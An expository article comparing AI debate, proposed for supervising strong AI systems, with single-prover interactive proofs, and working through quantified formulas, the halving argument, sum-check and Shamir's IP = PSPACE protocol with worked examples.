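# AI debate and single-prover interactive proofs: two routes to PSPACE

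## Untrusted provers, limited verifiers and polynomial space

AI debate and interactive proofs both let a weak but trusted party check the answers of a far more powerful party that it does not trust. In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. In an interactive proof, a single system defends its answer against random questions from the checking party. Computer scientists worked out the mathematics of both in the 1970s and 1980s. Debate became an AI safety proposal in 2018, as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly.

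AI debate and interactive proofs both address how a limited verifier can check the claims of a stronger prover it does not trust. For example, a strong Go program may propose a move to a novice who could not have found it but must decide whether to accept it. As Irving, Christiano and Amodei observed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), only someone roughly as strong as the program can judge the move on sight. If the novice rejects every such move, the program is of no use to them, but accepting every move leaves them unprotected if the program is wrong or dishonest.

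### The common model

In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, this predicament becomes a question with exact answers. A *prover* is a powerful, untrusted party that tries to convince a *verifier* of an answer. The verifier is the weak, trusted party that decides which answer to accept. When the verifier is a human, or a model standing in for one, it is usually called the *judge*. Debate has two provers, called *debaters*, and what one wins the other loses. The questions are all yes-or-no, such as "can Black force a win from this position?", and n is the length of the question in symbols.

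The verifier works in *polynomial time*, which means that on a question of length n it takes at most about n^k steps, for some fixed exponent k. With k = 2 and n = 1,000, that is a million steps, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. For the same n, a procedure that needs 2^n steps would take more than 10^301 steps. "Polynomial" is only a rough stand-in for "feasible", since n^100 is also a polynomial, but theorists like it because whether a procedure runs in polynomial time hardly depends on the details of the machine.

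The provers have unlimited computing power. This imbalance between prover and verifier goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, in which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) required that a theorem-proving procedure make it possible to prove true statements, impossible to prove false ones, and easy for the verifier to do its part, however long the prover has to compute. Assuming unlimited power is cautious when a single prover may lie, because if an all-powerful liar cannot fool the verifier, a weaker one cannot either. The assumption is generous to an *honest prover*, one that follows the strategy the protocol prescribes for the true answer, since that strategy may require work that no real machine could do. Irving and colleagues also give their debaters unlimited power, so they call their complexity results analogies and do not expect practical learning systems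 to reach the theoretical limit.

### P, NP and PSPACE

The class P consists of the problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve by itself, so the verifier needs no prover for them. One example is finding the shortest driving route between two towns, which a satellite navigator does in moments.

The next class, NP, contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a written proof of polynomial length that the verifier can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding out whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. There are too many groups of 300 to try them all, but if a prover supplies a list of 300 names, the verifier only has to look up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. The prover sends one message, and the verifier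 doesn't reply. Goldwasser and colleagues described these as the proofs that can be "written down in a book". The definition covers only "yes" answers. If no such group of friends exists, nobody knows of a comparably short proof that would show this in general.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. Go is again an example, if the board can be any size and the rules limit the number of moves to a polynomial in n. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) explains both conditions with checkers. The ordinary 8-by-8 board has only finitely many positions, so one cannot ask how the difficulty grows with the size of the board. On larger boards with no polynomial limit on the number of moves, deciding who wins can take exponential time.

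If the length of the game is capped, a machine can use brute force to find out whether Black has a forced win, with very little memory. It plays one game to the end, notes who won, takes back the last move and tries another, writing over the same memory each time. This takes an extremely long time, but at any moment the machine stores only the current line of play and a few notes on it. A written proof of the kind NP allows seems impossible, because it would have to contain Black's reply to everything White might do. If White has 100 possible moves on each of 20 turns, that comes to 10^40 lines of play.

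Irving and colleagues compare these classes to ways of supervising an AI system. Where a person can supply the right answer, the system can learn by imitation, which corresponds to P. Where a person cannot produce the answer but can recognise a good one, as with a robot doing a backflip, the system can learn from the person's judgements, which corresponds to NP. On harder tasks, even an explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system might point out the flaw, but its objection may also be flawed, and so may the reply to it. Such chains of objection and reply lead up to PSPACE.

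Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. If P and PSPACE were the same class, the verifier could answer every question in PSPACE by itself and would not need provers. Almost no one in the field believes they are the same, but no one has proved that they differ, even though AI systems settled many old questions about computation in 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying a logical formula, needs time 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c above zero. The new algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), beats that bound but is still far slower than any polynomial-time algorithm. A month later, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations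 that use only addition and multiplication. It was a major result, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), its techniques are not strong enough to separate the traditional classes. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow still counted P versus NP as open.

P ≠ PSPACE should be easier to prove than P ≠ NP, since P ≠ NP implies it. Ryan Williams took the most striking recent step by showing that, on a standard type of machine, any computation of t steps can run in memory of about √(t log t). *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (Williams, 2026) surveys this bound and its background. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) derives from the bound that some problems solvable with memory proportional to the input length n need almost n² time. Separating P from PSPACE requires a problem in PSPACE that cannot be solved in time proportional to n^k for any fixed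 k. Williams's method would produce one if the memory could be reduced from roughly t^(1/2) to t^ε for every ε above zero.

### Quantified Boolean formulas

A protocol for all of PSPACE, including questions about Go and long physical simulations, needs to handle only one kind of question, which is whether a given quantified Boolean formula is true. A *quantified Boolean formula* is a true-or-false statement about bits of the form "there is x such that for all y there is z ...", followed by a condition that uses only AND, OR and NOT. Logicians write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for all".

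Two very small formulas show how much the order of the quantifiers matters:

- ∀x ∃y (y ≠ x): for every bit x there is a bit y different from x.
- ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x): there is a bit x such that every bit y differs from x.

In both formulas, y ≠ x abbreviates "(x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y)". The first formula is true because y can be 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1. The second is false because, for either value of x, the condition fails when y equals x.

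*IP = PSPACE* (Mittmann, 2006) sets out a recursive algorithm for evaluating formulas like these. The algorithm sets the first variable to 0, evaluates the rest of the formula, keeps the one-bit result and erases its working. It then does the same with the variable set to 1 and combines the two results, using OR if the quantifier was "there is" and AND if it was "for all". In the true formula, when x = 0, the condition is false for y = 0 and true for y = 1, so the inner OR gives true. The same happens when x = 1, so the outer AND gives true. In the swapped formula, the inner AND gives false for both values of x, so the outer OR gives false. Two variables have only four combinations to try, but 100 variables have 2^100, far too many for the verifier. The memory required, however, grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, so evaluating quantified formulas is in PSPACE.

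Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, a theorem that Mittmann credits to Stockmeyer and Meyer in 1973. The proof describes a long computation by its midpoint. Suppose the state of a machine fits into m bits. The machine then has at most 2^m different states, and if it ever stops, it stops within that many steps. It gets from state A to state B in 2^m steps exactly when there is a midpoint state Z such that, for both halves of the journey (A to Z, and Z to B), the machine gets from one end to the other in half as many steps. "There is a midpoint" is one quantifier and "for both halves" is another. Each half can be split in the same way, and after m halvings only single steps are left, which are easy to check. Writing out the two halves separately would double the formula each time, but the "for both halves" quantifier lets one piece of text cover both, so the finished formula has polynomial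 length although it describes an exponentially long computation.

Anyone who can settle quantified formulas can thus settle every problem in PSPACE, after a translation that the verifier can do for itself.

### Two histories

The mathematics of debate is much older than the proposal to use it on AI systems. Two papers at the same 1976 symposium, one by Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer and the other by Dexter Kozen, introduced what became the alternating machine. The three published a joint journal version, *Alternation*, in 1981. A nondeterministic machine, the traditional model for NP, can branch into several possible next steps, and it accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance. An alternating machine also has steps at which it accepts only if all branches lead to acceptance. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines running in polynomial time solve exactly the problems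 in PSPACE.

Fortnow retells this as a game. Two players take turns writing down bits, and after polynomially many turns a fixed polynomial-time judge reads the bits and names the winner. One player makes the "there is" choices and the other the "for all" choices, and deciding whether the first player can force a win is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. AI debate uses the same kind of game for training. In 2018, Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by self-play to argue against each other in front of a human judge, with the verdict as the reward. Their proof that debate reaches PSPACE takes only a few lines because it relies almost entirely on the older theorem about quantified formulas.

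The other history begins in 1985, when two groups independently presented a new notion of proof at the same conference. Goldwasser and colleagues contrasted the proof in a book, which has to answer every possible question in advance, with the proof "explained in class", where the lecturer has to answer only the questions that listeners ask. Their verifier may toss coins to choose its questions, but it has to tolerate a very small chance of error. In László Babai's version, the Arthur–Merlin game, the verifier is King Arthur and the prover is the wizard Merlin, who sees the results of all of Arthur's coin tosses. IP, for "interactive polynomial time", is the class of problems for which one prover can convince a randomized polynomial-time verifier by exchanging messages.

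At first IP looked like a modest extension of NP. By Mittmann's chronology, Christos Papadimitriou had already shown in 1983 that every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, but few expected IP to be nearly as large as PSPACE. The 1985 paper mentions Papadimitriou's "games against nature", which characterise PSPACE, but rejects them as an inefficient way to communicate a proof.

The gap closed within a month, according to the dates Mittmann gives. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan showed that several provers who cannot talk to one another can prove any statement with a fixed number of switches between "there is" and "for all". On 13 December, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan did the same with a single prover. They turned logical formulas into polynomials, so that a false claim about a formula becomes a false claim about a polynomial, which a random test is very likely to expose. On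 26 December, Adi Shamir removed the limit on the number of switches and so obtained all of PSPACE. The journal version, Shamir's *IP = PSPACE*, appeared in October 1992.

### The same class twice

Side by side, the two theorems look like this:

- **Debate.** For every problem in PSPACE, and for no other problem, there is a polynomial-time judge such that, when both debaters play optimally for polynomially many turns, the debater on the side of the true answer wins.
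- **Interactive proof.** For every problem in PSPACE, and for no other problem, there is a randomized polynomial-time verifier such that an honest prover gets every true claim accepted, while no prover, whatever its strategy, gets a false claim accepted except with small probability.

Neither debate nor interactive proofs can solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out how the best play ends in both. As in capped Go, it goes through the tree of all possible conversations one branch at a time. At each turn in a debate, it looks for the best move for the debater who is speaking, while in an interactive proof it looks for the prover's best message and averages over the verifier's coin tosses.

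The two models are equally powerful by the usual measure of complexity theory, since both reach PSPACE, but their theorems rest on different assumptions. The debate theorem depends on two provers who both play optimally, while the interactive proof theorem depends on a verifier that can use randomness and allows a single prover of any kind.

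## How two debaters settle a quantified formula

A quantified formula becomes a debate when each debater controls one kind of quantifier. Irving and colleagues call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice chooses the bits for the "there is" variables and tries to make the condition at the end of the formula true, while Bob chooses the bits for the "for all" variables and tries to make it false. They choose in the order the variables appear, and each sees all the earlier choices. When every variable has a value, the verifier evaluates the condition once. If the condition is true, Alice wins and the verifier declares the whole formula true; otherwise, Bob wins and the verifier declares the formula false.

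In the MIT lecture *19. Games, Generalized Geography*, Sipser says that mathematicians often think of quantifiers as moves in a game. It is very hard to get a feeling for a statement with six alternating quantifiers, but not for a game with six moves.

### Playing the small formulas

In ∀x ∃y (y ≠ x), the "for all" variable comes first, so Bob moves first. If he picks x = 0, Alice answers y = 1, and if he picks x = 1, she answers y = 0. The two bits differ either way, so Alice wins, and the formula is true.

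In ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x), Alice chooses the bit x first. Whichever bit she chooses, Bob copies it for y, so y ≠ x fails and Bob wins. The formula is false, so Bob is the debater on the true side.

*Lecture Notes 7* (Bun, 2023) gives the slightly longer example ∃x ∀y ∃z ((x OR y) AND z). Alice starts with x = 1, which makes "x OR y" true whatever value Bob picks for y. After his move, she sets z = 1 and wins.

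In each game, one debater has a *forced win*, a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does. We can show that Alice has one exactly when the formula is true by working backwards from the end of the game. When no variables are left, the condition is either true or false, and the verifier's verdict matches it. We then assume that the claim holds for all formulas with one variable fewer.

- If the formula begins with "there is x", it is true exactly when at least one value of x leaves a true formula. Alice can then choose that value and win from there.
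- If the formula begins with "for all x", it is true exactly when both values of x leave a true formula. Alice can then win whichever value Bob chooses.

When the formula is false, the same reasoning with the roles exchanged gives Bob a forced win.

Every problem in PSPACE translates into a quantified formula, so it has a debate that the debater on the true side can win. This is the theorem of the 2018 paper. Which problems debate covers depends on the number of turns. With no statements, debate covers only P, and with a single statement by Alice it covers NP. If Bob may reply once, debate can settle questions of the form "there is x such that for all y ...", a class called Σ₂P. Any fixed number of turns corresponds to one level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of classes inside PSPACE. To cover all of PSPACE, the number of turns must be able to grow as a polynomial in the length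 of the question.

### Why debate goes no further than PSPACE

Irving and colleagues head their argument "DEBATE = PSPACE", but they state a theorem for only one direction, that PSPACE problems have debates. The other direction follows from Chandra and colleagues' work on alternating machines.

Let V be 1 if the verifier picks Alice at the end of a debate about question q, and 0 if it picks Bob. Alice wants V to be as large as possible and Bob wants it to be as small as possible. If Alice makes the statements a₁, a₂, ... and Bob replies with b₁, b₂, ..., the result of optimal play over k rounds is

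max over a₁, min over b₁, ..., max over aₖ, min over bₖ of V(q, a₁, b₁, ..., aₖ, bₖ).

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use nested maxima and minima of the same kind to find the best play in a simplified model of debate. They explain that the result is well defined because, once the debaters have announced their answers, each sees every argument as it is made and one's gain is the other's loss. In such games, all optimal strategies lead to the same expected result.

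Computing the expression takes only a polynomial amount of memory. A debate of 300 one-bit statements can go in 2^300 different ways, but the machine tries them one at a time. At each turn it compares the results of the two possible moves and keeps the larger if the move was Alice's and the smaller if it was Bob's. At any moment it stores 300 bits for the current line of play, at most another 300 for the best result so far at each turn, and the verifier's scratch work, which it erases after each debate. The scratch work fits in polynomial memory because the verifier runs in polynomial time. The same method handles longer statements, since a 50-bit message counts as 50 moves in a row by the same debater.

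For quantified formulas, this is the recursive algorithm Mittmann describes, because the OR of two bits is their maximum and the AND is their minimum.

### Halving a dispute

Debaters can argue about a real computation directly by repeatedly halving the disputed part. They then don't have to translate the computation into a quantified formula and argue about its bits, which few people would want to do.

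Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but there are 2^n numbers of up to n bits, too many to test one by one. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are actually 18. She must split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob says which half she got wrong. Alice then splits her count for that half, and they repeat this until they reach a single number. One possible debate runs as follows.

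| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Correct count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 51 |

Alice ends up claiming that 51 is prime. The verifier never sees the column of correct counts. It checks six additions, finds that 51 = 3 × 17, and declares Bob the winner.

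Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have removed it. Her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob can challenge the wrong half at each split until he reaches a false claim about a single number. If she had started with the correct total, 18, she could have given the correct count at every split, and any challenge by Bob would have led to a true claim.

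The same method works for a long computation, with machine states in place of counts. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a machine's starting state but disagree about its state after 2^20 = 1,048,576 steps. Alice claims a state for the midpoint, after 524,288 steps. If Bob rejects it, the dispute moves to the first half. If he accepts it, they agree on where the second half begins but disagree on where it ends, so the dispute moves there. After ten rounds 1,024 steps are left, and after twenty rounds only one is left. The verifier carries out that step and compares the result with Alice's claim.

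If each state takes 1,000 bits to write down, the twenty midpoints take 20,000 bits, while a full record of the computation would take about a billion. The difference grows with the length of the computation. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory may run for as many as 2^1000 steps before it stops. Nobody could write out a record that long, but 1,000 rounds of halving are enough to settle any dispute about it, and the debate is then about 1,000 × 1,000 bits long. More generally, Chandra and colleagues found that an alternating machine can solve any problem that needs memory S in time proportional to at most S². Translating a computation into a quantified formula expresses this same game in logic, with Alice choosing the midpoint and Bob choosing the half. Bun presents the game first and then the formula.

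Halving depends on each step having only one correct outcome. Irving and colleagues point out that if the computation is a simulation with random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is very improbable. Bob then has no wrong step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question makes the theorem hold again, but they doubt that real AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, particularly if the simulated process is chaotic.

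Engineers have met a milder form of this difficulty. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking machine-learning jobs, such as training a language model, that a client outsources. Two or more companies do the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step at which they diverged, then the first operation within that step, and redoes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Canetti and colleagues (2013) proposed searching for the point of divergence by halving, though Arun and colleagues found it quicker to compare up to a hundred checkpoints at once. The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest. But computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and two honest companies with different chips may get different results.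 Arun and colleagues had to write a software library that makes all machines do their sums in the same order.

### One path through the tree

A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible plays, but the verifier reads only one. It substitutes that play's 100 bits into a condition made of AND, OR and NOT and evaluates it. This requires no algebra or coin tosses, and the verifier doesn't have to judge whether any move was good. Similarly, a beginner watching two professionals play Go can check that they follow the rules and count the final score without understanding the moves.

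Irving and colleagues note that debate still reaches PSPACE when the verifier can follow only a few consecutive statements at a time, as long as each statement has polynomial length. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reading further by having the debaters argue about the verifier's own calculation. One debater writes down the result of every elementary operation, and the other may point to one that is wrong. The verifier reads the location of that operation and checks it alone. For a calculation of a million operations, this means reading about 23 bits.

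A single path reliably gives the answer for the whole tree only if the debaters choose their moves well. Suppose Alice mistakenly starts with x = 0 in Bun's formula. Bob answers y = 0, which makes "x OR y" false whatever she does with z. The verifier then declares a true formula false, and the three bits it reads don't show that Alice would have won with a different first move.

Only the debater on the true side has to play well, because a forced win works against any opponent. But the verifier doesn't know which debater that is, so it can trust the result only if it has reason to think that either debater would win from a winning position.

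A debater may need a great deal of knowledge to play well. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below 2^20, and at each split she gives a correct count for one half and a false count for the other. Bob always wins if he knows the correct counts, but if he can only guess which half is wrong, he has to guess right twenty times in a row, and his chance of catching her is about one in a million. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that the debater on the true side can win with limited running time.

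With real AI systems, Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice may tell lies that Bob cannot refute. They propose using the same neural network for both sides, which prevents a mismatch but does not ensure that either side plays well. If neither copy knows how many primes there are, the winner may just have been lucky.

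## How one prover convinces a verifier in Shamir's protocol

If Bob leaves the debate, Alice can no longer convince the verifier by playing the game, because she would choose the "for all" bits to suit herself. For example, the formula ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x) is false, but if Alice controls both variables, she can satisfy y ≠ x by setting x = 0 and y = 1.

The verifier could choose the "for all" bits in Bob's place, but it doesn't know which bits would expose a false claim, and random ones may almost never do so. For example, the formula "for all x₁, for all x₂, ..., for all x₁₀₀, (x₁ OR x₂ OR ... OR x₁₀₀)" is false because the condition in parentheses fails when all hundred bits are 0. A verifier that tosses a coin for each bit has one chance in 2^100 of finding that case.

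*Lecture 37* (Minea, 2019) shows that counting runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a prover states how many settings of n bits make a condition true, then splits the total bit by bit, as in the dispute over primes. If the verifier asks the prover to keep splitting both halves, it will catch any lie, but the number of counts doubles with each bit and reaches 2^n. If it tosses a coin and follows only one half each time, the work stays manageable, but it is no more likely to catch a lie than a Bob who has to guess which half is false.

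In Shamir's protocol, the prover has to answer with polynomials, and a polynomial that is wrong at 0 or 1 is also wrong at nearly every other number. The verifier can therefore pick a random number from a large range and continue from there, without anyone having to find the false half.

### Turning a formula into arithmetic

*Arithmetization* rewrites a logical formula as a polynomial that agrees with it on zeros and ones. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, and each logical operation has a counterpart:

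| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| NOT a | 1 − a |
| a AND b | a · b |
| a OR b | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) |
| for all x, p(x) | p(0) · p(1) |
| there is x such that p(x) | p(0) + p(1) |

The rule for OR replaces "a or b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), because "a or b" fails only if both fail. This multiplies out to a + b − ab, but Rao (2023), in *Lecture 9*, warns against using the expanded form in long formulas. It contains a and b twice each, so a chain of nested ORs could double in length at every step. The unexpanded form contains each only once, which keeps the polynomial about as long as the formula.

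The condition y ≠ x from the small formulas can serve as an example. It holds when at least one of the two bits is 1 but not both, that is, when (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). The rules turn this into

P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy).

P(0, 1) and P(1, 0) are 1, while P(0, 0) and P(1, 1) are 0, which matches y ≠ x. Replacing ∀ with a product and ∃ with a sum turns the true formula ∀x ∃y (y ≠ x) into (0 + 1) · (1 + 0) = 1 and the false formula ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x) into 0 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 0.

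Starting from zeros and ones, no step produces a negative number. A sum of two nonnegative numbers is positive exactly when at least one of them is, just as "there is" needs one true case. A product is positive exactly when both numbers are, just as "for all" needs both cases to be true. So a quantified formula is true exactly when its number is greater than zero, which turns the prover's claim that the formula is true into a claim about a number.

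Computing that number directly is as hard as evaluating the formula, since it still involves all 2^n settings of the bits. But P also has values at points where the variables aren't bits, such as x = 5 and y = 10, and the verifier can easily compute P at any one point. The protocol reduces the claim about all the settings to a claim about the value of P at one such point.

All the arithmetic takes place in a *finite field*. The simplest kind uses the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and replaces the result of each operation with its remainder after division by p. If p = 101, for example, 102 becomes 1 and −20 becomes 81. This keeps the numbers short and gives the verifier a finite set to draw from at random.

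The protocol relies on the fact from school algebra that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once. In general, the difference between the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. At each point r where they agree, the difference is zero, so it has a factor of (x − r). Dividing out each factor lowers the degree by one, so there can be at most d such points.

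Mittmann stresses that the arithmetic must take place in a field, or the prover could cheat. The integers modulo 8 are not a field, because 8 is not prime, and there the polynomial x² − 1 has four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7) even though its degree is 2.

### The sum-check protocol

The *sum-check protocol* checks a claimed sum over exponentially many inputs by evaluating one polynomial at one random point. Suppose a polynomial P has n variables and degree at most d, and the prover claims that its values add up to S over all 2^n ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. If P comes from a logical condition, S is the number of settings that satisfy the condition. Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, describes the exchange in these steps:

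1. The prover leaves x₁ open, sums P over all values of the other bits, and sends the result, a polynomial Q₁(z) in a single variable.
2. The verifier checks that Q₁ has degree at most d and that Q₁(0) + Q₁(1) = S. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier draws a random field element α₁ and sends it to the prover. The prover now has to defend a new claim, that the sum of P(α₁, x₂, ..., xₙ) over the remaining bits is Q₁(α₁).
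4. They do the same for x₂, x₃ and so on. When every variable has a random value, the verifier computes P(α₁, ..., αₙ) itself and accepts if the result matches the last claim.

Each message has at most d + 1 coefficients, and each round removes one variable. An honest prover with a true claim always succeeds because it sends the true polynomials, which pass every check.

*Lecture Notes 22* considers two cases for a round that begins with a false claim. If the prover sends the true polynomial, its values at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum rather than the claimed one, so the verifier rejects at once. If the prover sends a different polynomial, that polynomial agrees with the true one on at most d of the p field elements, so the random draw hits one of these with probability at most d/p. If the draw misses, the next round begins with another false claim. If every draw misses, the prover ends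 with a false claim about P(α₁, ..., αₙ), which the verifier can detect by computing the value. Over n rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most nd/p.

Suppose a condition has 100 variables and 400 clauses. Each clause joins three variables or their negations by OR, and the clauses are joined by AND. The condition's polynomial has degree at most 3 × 400 = 1,200. The prime should be larger than 2^100 so that two different counts can't leave the same remainder. A prover that misstates the number of satisfying settings, even by one, goes undetected with probability below 100 × 1,200 / 2^100, which is less than one in 10^25.

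Lund, Fortnow and colleagues first used the technique in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992), where they applied it to the permanent, a number computed from a square table. If the entries record which of n people can do which of n jobs, the permanent counts the ways to give each person a different job they can do. It is a sum of n! terms, and no fast way to compute it is known. At one stage of the protocol, the verifier has the prover's values for the permanents of two tables, C and D, either or both of which may be false. It asks the prover for the polynomial f(x) = permanent of C + x(D − C), which equals the permanent of C at x = 0 and that of D at x = 1. The verifier checks that the prover's polynomial matches the stated values at these two points. It then picks a random number a and continues with the single claim that the permanent of C + a(D − C) equals the polynomial's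 value at a. If either original value was false, the prover's polynomial is also false, and the new claim is almost certainly false.

Sum-check treats the cases x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 in the same way, merging the claims about them into one claim that is very likely to be false if either original claim was. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai writes that it was "immediately clear" that one could apply the protocol directly to logical formulas, without the permanent.

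### A false formula over the field of 101 elements

For quantified formulas, the verifier uses the same procedure, except that at each "for all" it checks that the product of the values at 0 and 1, rather than their sum, equals the current claim. The false formula ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x) is small enough to work through by hand with p = 101.

The formula's true number is 0, but a cheating prover says that it is 1. The prover must then send a polynomial in x, which should be the product of P(x, 0) and P(x, 1). Since P(x, 0) = x and P(x, 1) = 1 − x, the true polynomial is x − x². It equals 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so sending it would expose the lie. The prover instead sends h(x) = x, which passes the verifier's check because h(0) + h(1) = 0 + 1 = 1, the claimed number.

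The verifier draws r = 5. The prover's polynomial gives h(5) = 5, while the true one gives 5 − 25 = −20, which is 81 in this field. The prover must therefore defend the false claim that P(5, 0) · P(5, 1) = 5.

The next polynomial should be P(5, y) = (5 − 4y)(1 − 5y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and −4, whose product is −20, or 81 again. The prover drops the second factor and sends 5 − 4y. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, whose product is 5, so the verifier has no reason to reject yet.

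The verifier draws s = 10. At that point, the prover's polynomial gives 5 − 40 = −35, which is 66 modulo 101. No quantifiers are left, so the verifier computes P(5, 10) itself and gets (−35) · (−49) = 1,715, which is 99 modulo 101. The two values differ, so the verifier rejects.

| Stage | Prover's claim | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole formula | 1 | 0 |
| After the draw r = 5 | 5 | 81 |
| After the draw s = 10 | 66 | 99 |

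The prover could have escaped detection on either draw. The polynomials x and x − x² agree only at 0, so the chance on the first draw was 1 in 101. The polynomials 5 − 4y and (5 − 4y)(1 − 5y) agree at 0 and at 77, because 5 − 4 · 77 = −303 is a multiple of 101, so the chance on the second draw was 2 in 101. For other values of r, at most two values of s would let the prover escape, so this way of cheating works with probability below 3/101, or about 3 percent.

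The order of the messages matters. If the prover had known beforehand that the verifier would draw r = 5, it could have sent the polynomial 14 + 74x. Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 88, which add up to 102, or 1 modulo 101, so it passes the check. Its value at 5 is 384, or 81 modulo 101, which is the true value. The prover could then have told the truth for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would have accepted a false formula.

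The limit on the degree matters just as much. In this field x^100 equals 1 for every x except 0, so the polynomial x − x² + 1 − x^100 agrees with x − x² everywhere except at 0, where it equals 1 instead of 0. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. A verifier that allowed polynomials of degree 100 would miss this lie in 100 cases out of 101.

An honest prover can convince the verifier that the formula ∀x ∃y (y ≠ x) is true. The prover claims that the formula's number is 1 and sends the first polynomial, P(x, 0) + P(x, 1) = x + (1 − x) = 1. This polynomial is constant, so the verifier checks that 1 · 1 = 1. If the verifier draws r = 5 for x, the claim remains 1. The prover then sends P(5, y) = 5 − 29y + 20y², and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and −4, add up to 1. If the verifier draws s = 10 for y, the polynomial equals 99 modulo 101, which matches the verifier's own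 computation of P(5, 10). The checks would also succeed for any other draws.

The verifier can do that last computation because it has the condition written out. It could not get the value of P(5, 10) from a black box that accepted only bits.

### Why long formulas need more work

In long formulas, the degrees of the polynomials grow very large because every "for all" multiplies two polynomials. In the two-variable example, P(x, 0) and P(x, 1) have degree 1, but their product has degree 2. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, calculates that the prover's first polynomial may have a degree as high as 2^n · 3m for a formula with n variables and m clauses.

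Mittmann gives an example using the formula from the start of this section, "for all x₁, ..., for all x_k, x₁ OR ... OR x_k". His version of the protocol translates OR as addition, which also works as long as the only question is whether the result is positive. For k = 3, the first polynomial is x(x + 1)²(x + 2), which has degree 4. For k = 100, it has degree 2^99, and the prover would have to send about 6 × 10^29 coefficients. Even if the verifier could read them all, the random test would be unreliable unless the field were much larger than that number.

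In December 1989, this growth in degree was the obstacle to extending the new protocol from counting to PSPACE. Babai thinks perhaps somewhat more than a dozen people were trying to extend it, and he describes methods of his own that could not overcome the growth.

Shamir solved this by allowing only *simple* formulas, in which at most one "for all" stands between the quantifier that introduces a variable and any occurrence of that variable. A variable's degree can then double only once, and Mittmann shows that it never exceeds twice the length of the formula.

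Any formula can be made simple by giving variables new names. Foundations and Frontiers of Probabilistic Proofs' *Worksheet A.3* (2021) has students do this for a formula that, with the variables renamed, reads

∃x ∀y ((x OR y) AND ∀z (x OR z)).

The last x is too far from its quantifier, since both ∀y and ∀z come between them. The remedy is to introduce a copy of x just after ∀y:

∃x ∀y ∃x′ ((x′ = x) AND (x′ OR y) AND ∀z (x′ OR z)).

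Now only ∀y separates x from its quantifier, and only ∀z separates x′ from its quantifier. The condition x′ = x becomes the polynomial xx′ + (1 − x)(1 − x′), which is 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. The sum over x′ therefore has only one term that can be nonzero, and the formula's number doesn't change. Babai estimated that repeating this for all variables at most squares the formula's length.

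### Degree reduction

Alexander Shen soon found a simpler cure, which most textbooks and lecture notes now use. It leaves the formula alone and lowers the degree of the polynomials. For a bit x, x² equals x, and so do all higher powers. The protocol only needs the polynomials to be right on bits, so one can replace any polynomial p(x) by the straight line through its values at 0 and 1:

L(p) = (1 − x) · p(0) + x · p(1).

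The polynomial 5 − 29y + 20y² from the example has values 5 and −4 at 0 and 1, so L turns it into 5 − 9y. If a polynomial has several variables, applying L to each in turn leaves every variable with degree at most 1. The next "for all" can raise this only to 2 before the following reductions bring it down again.

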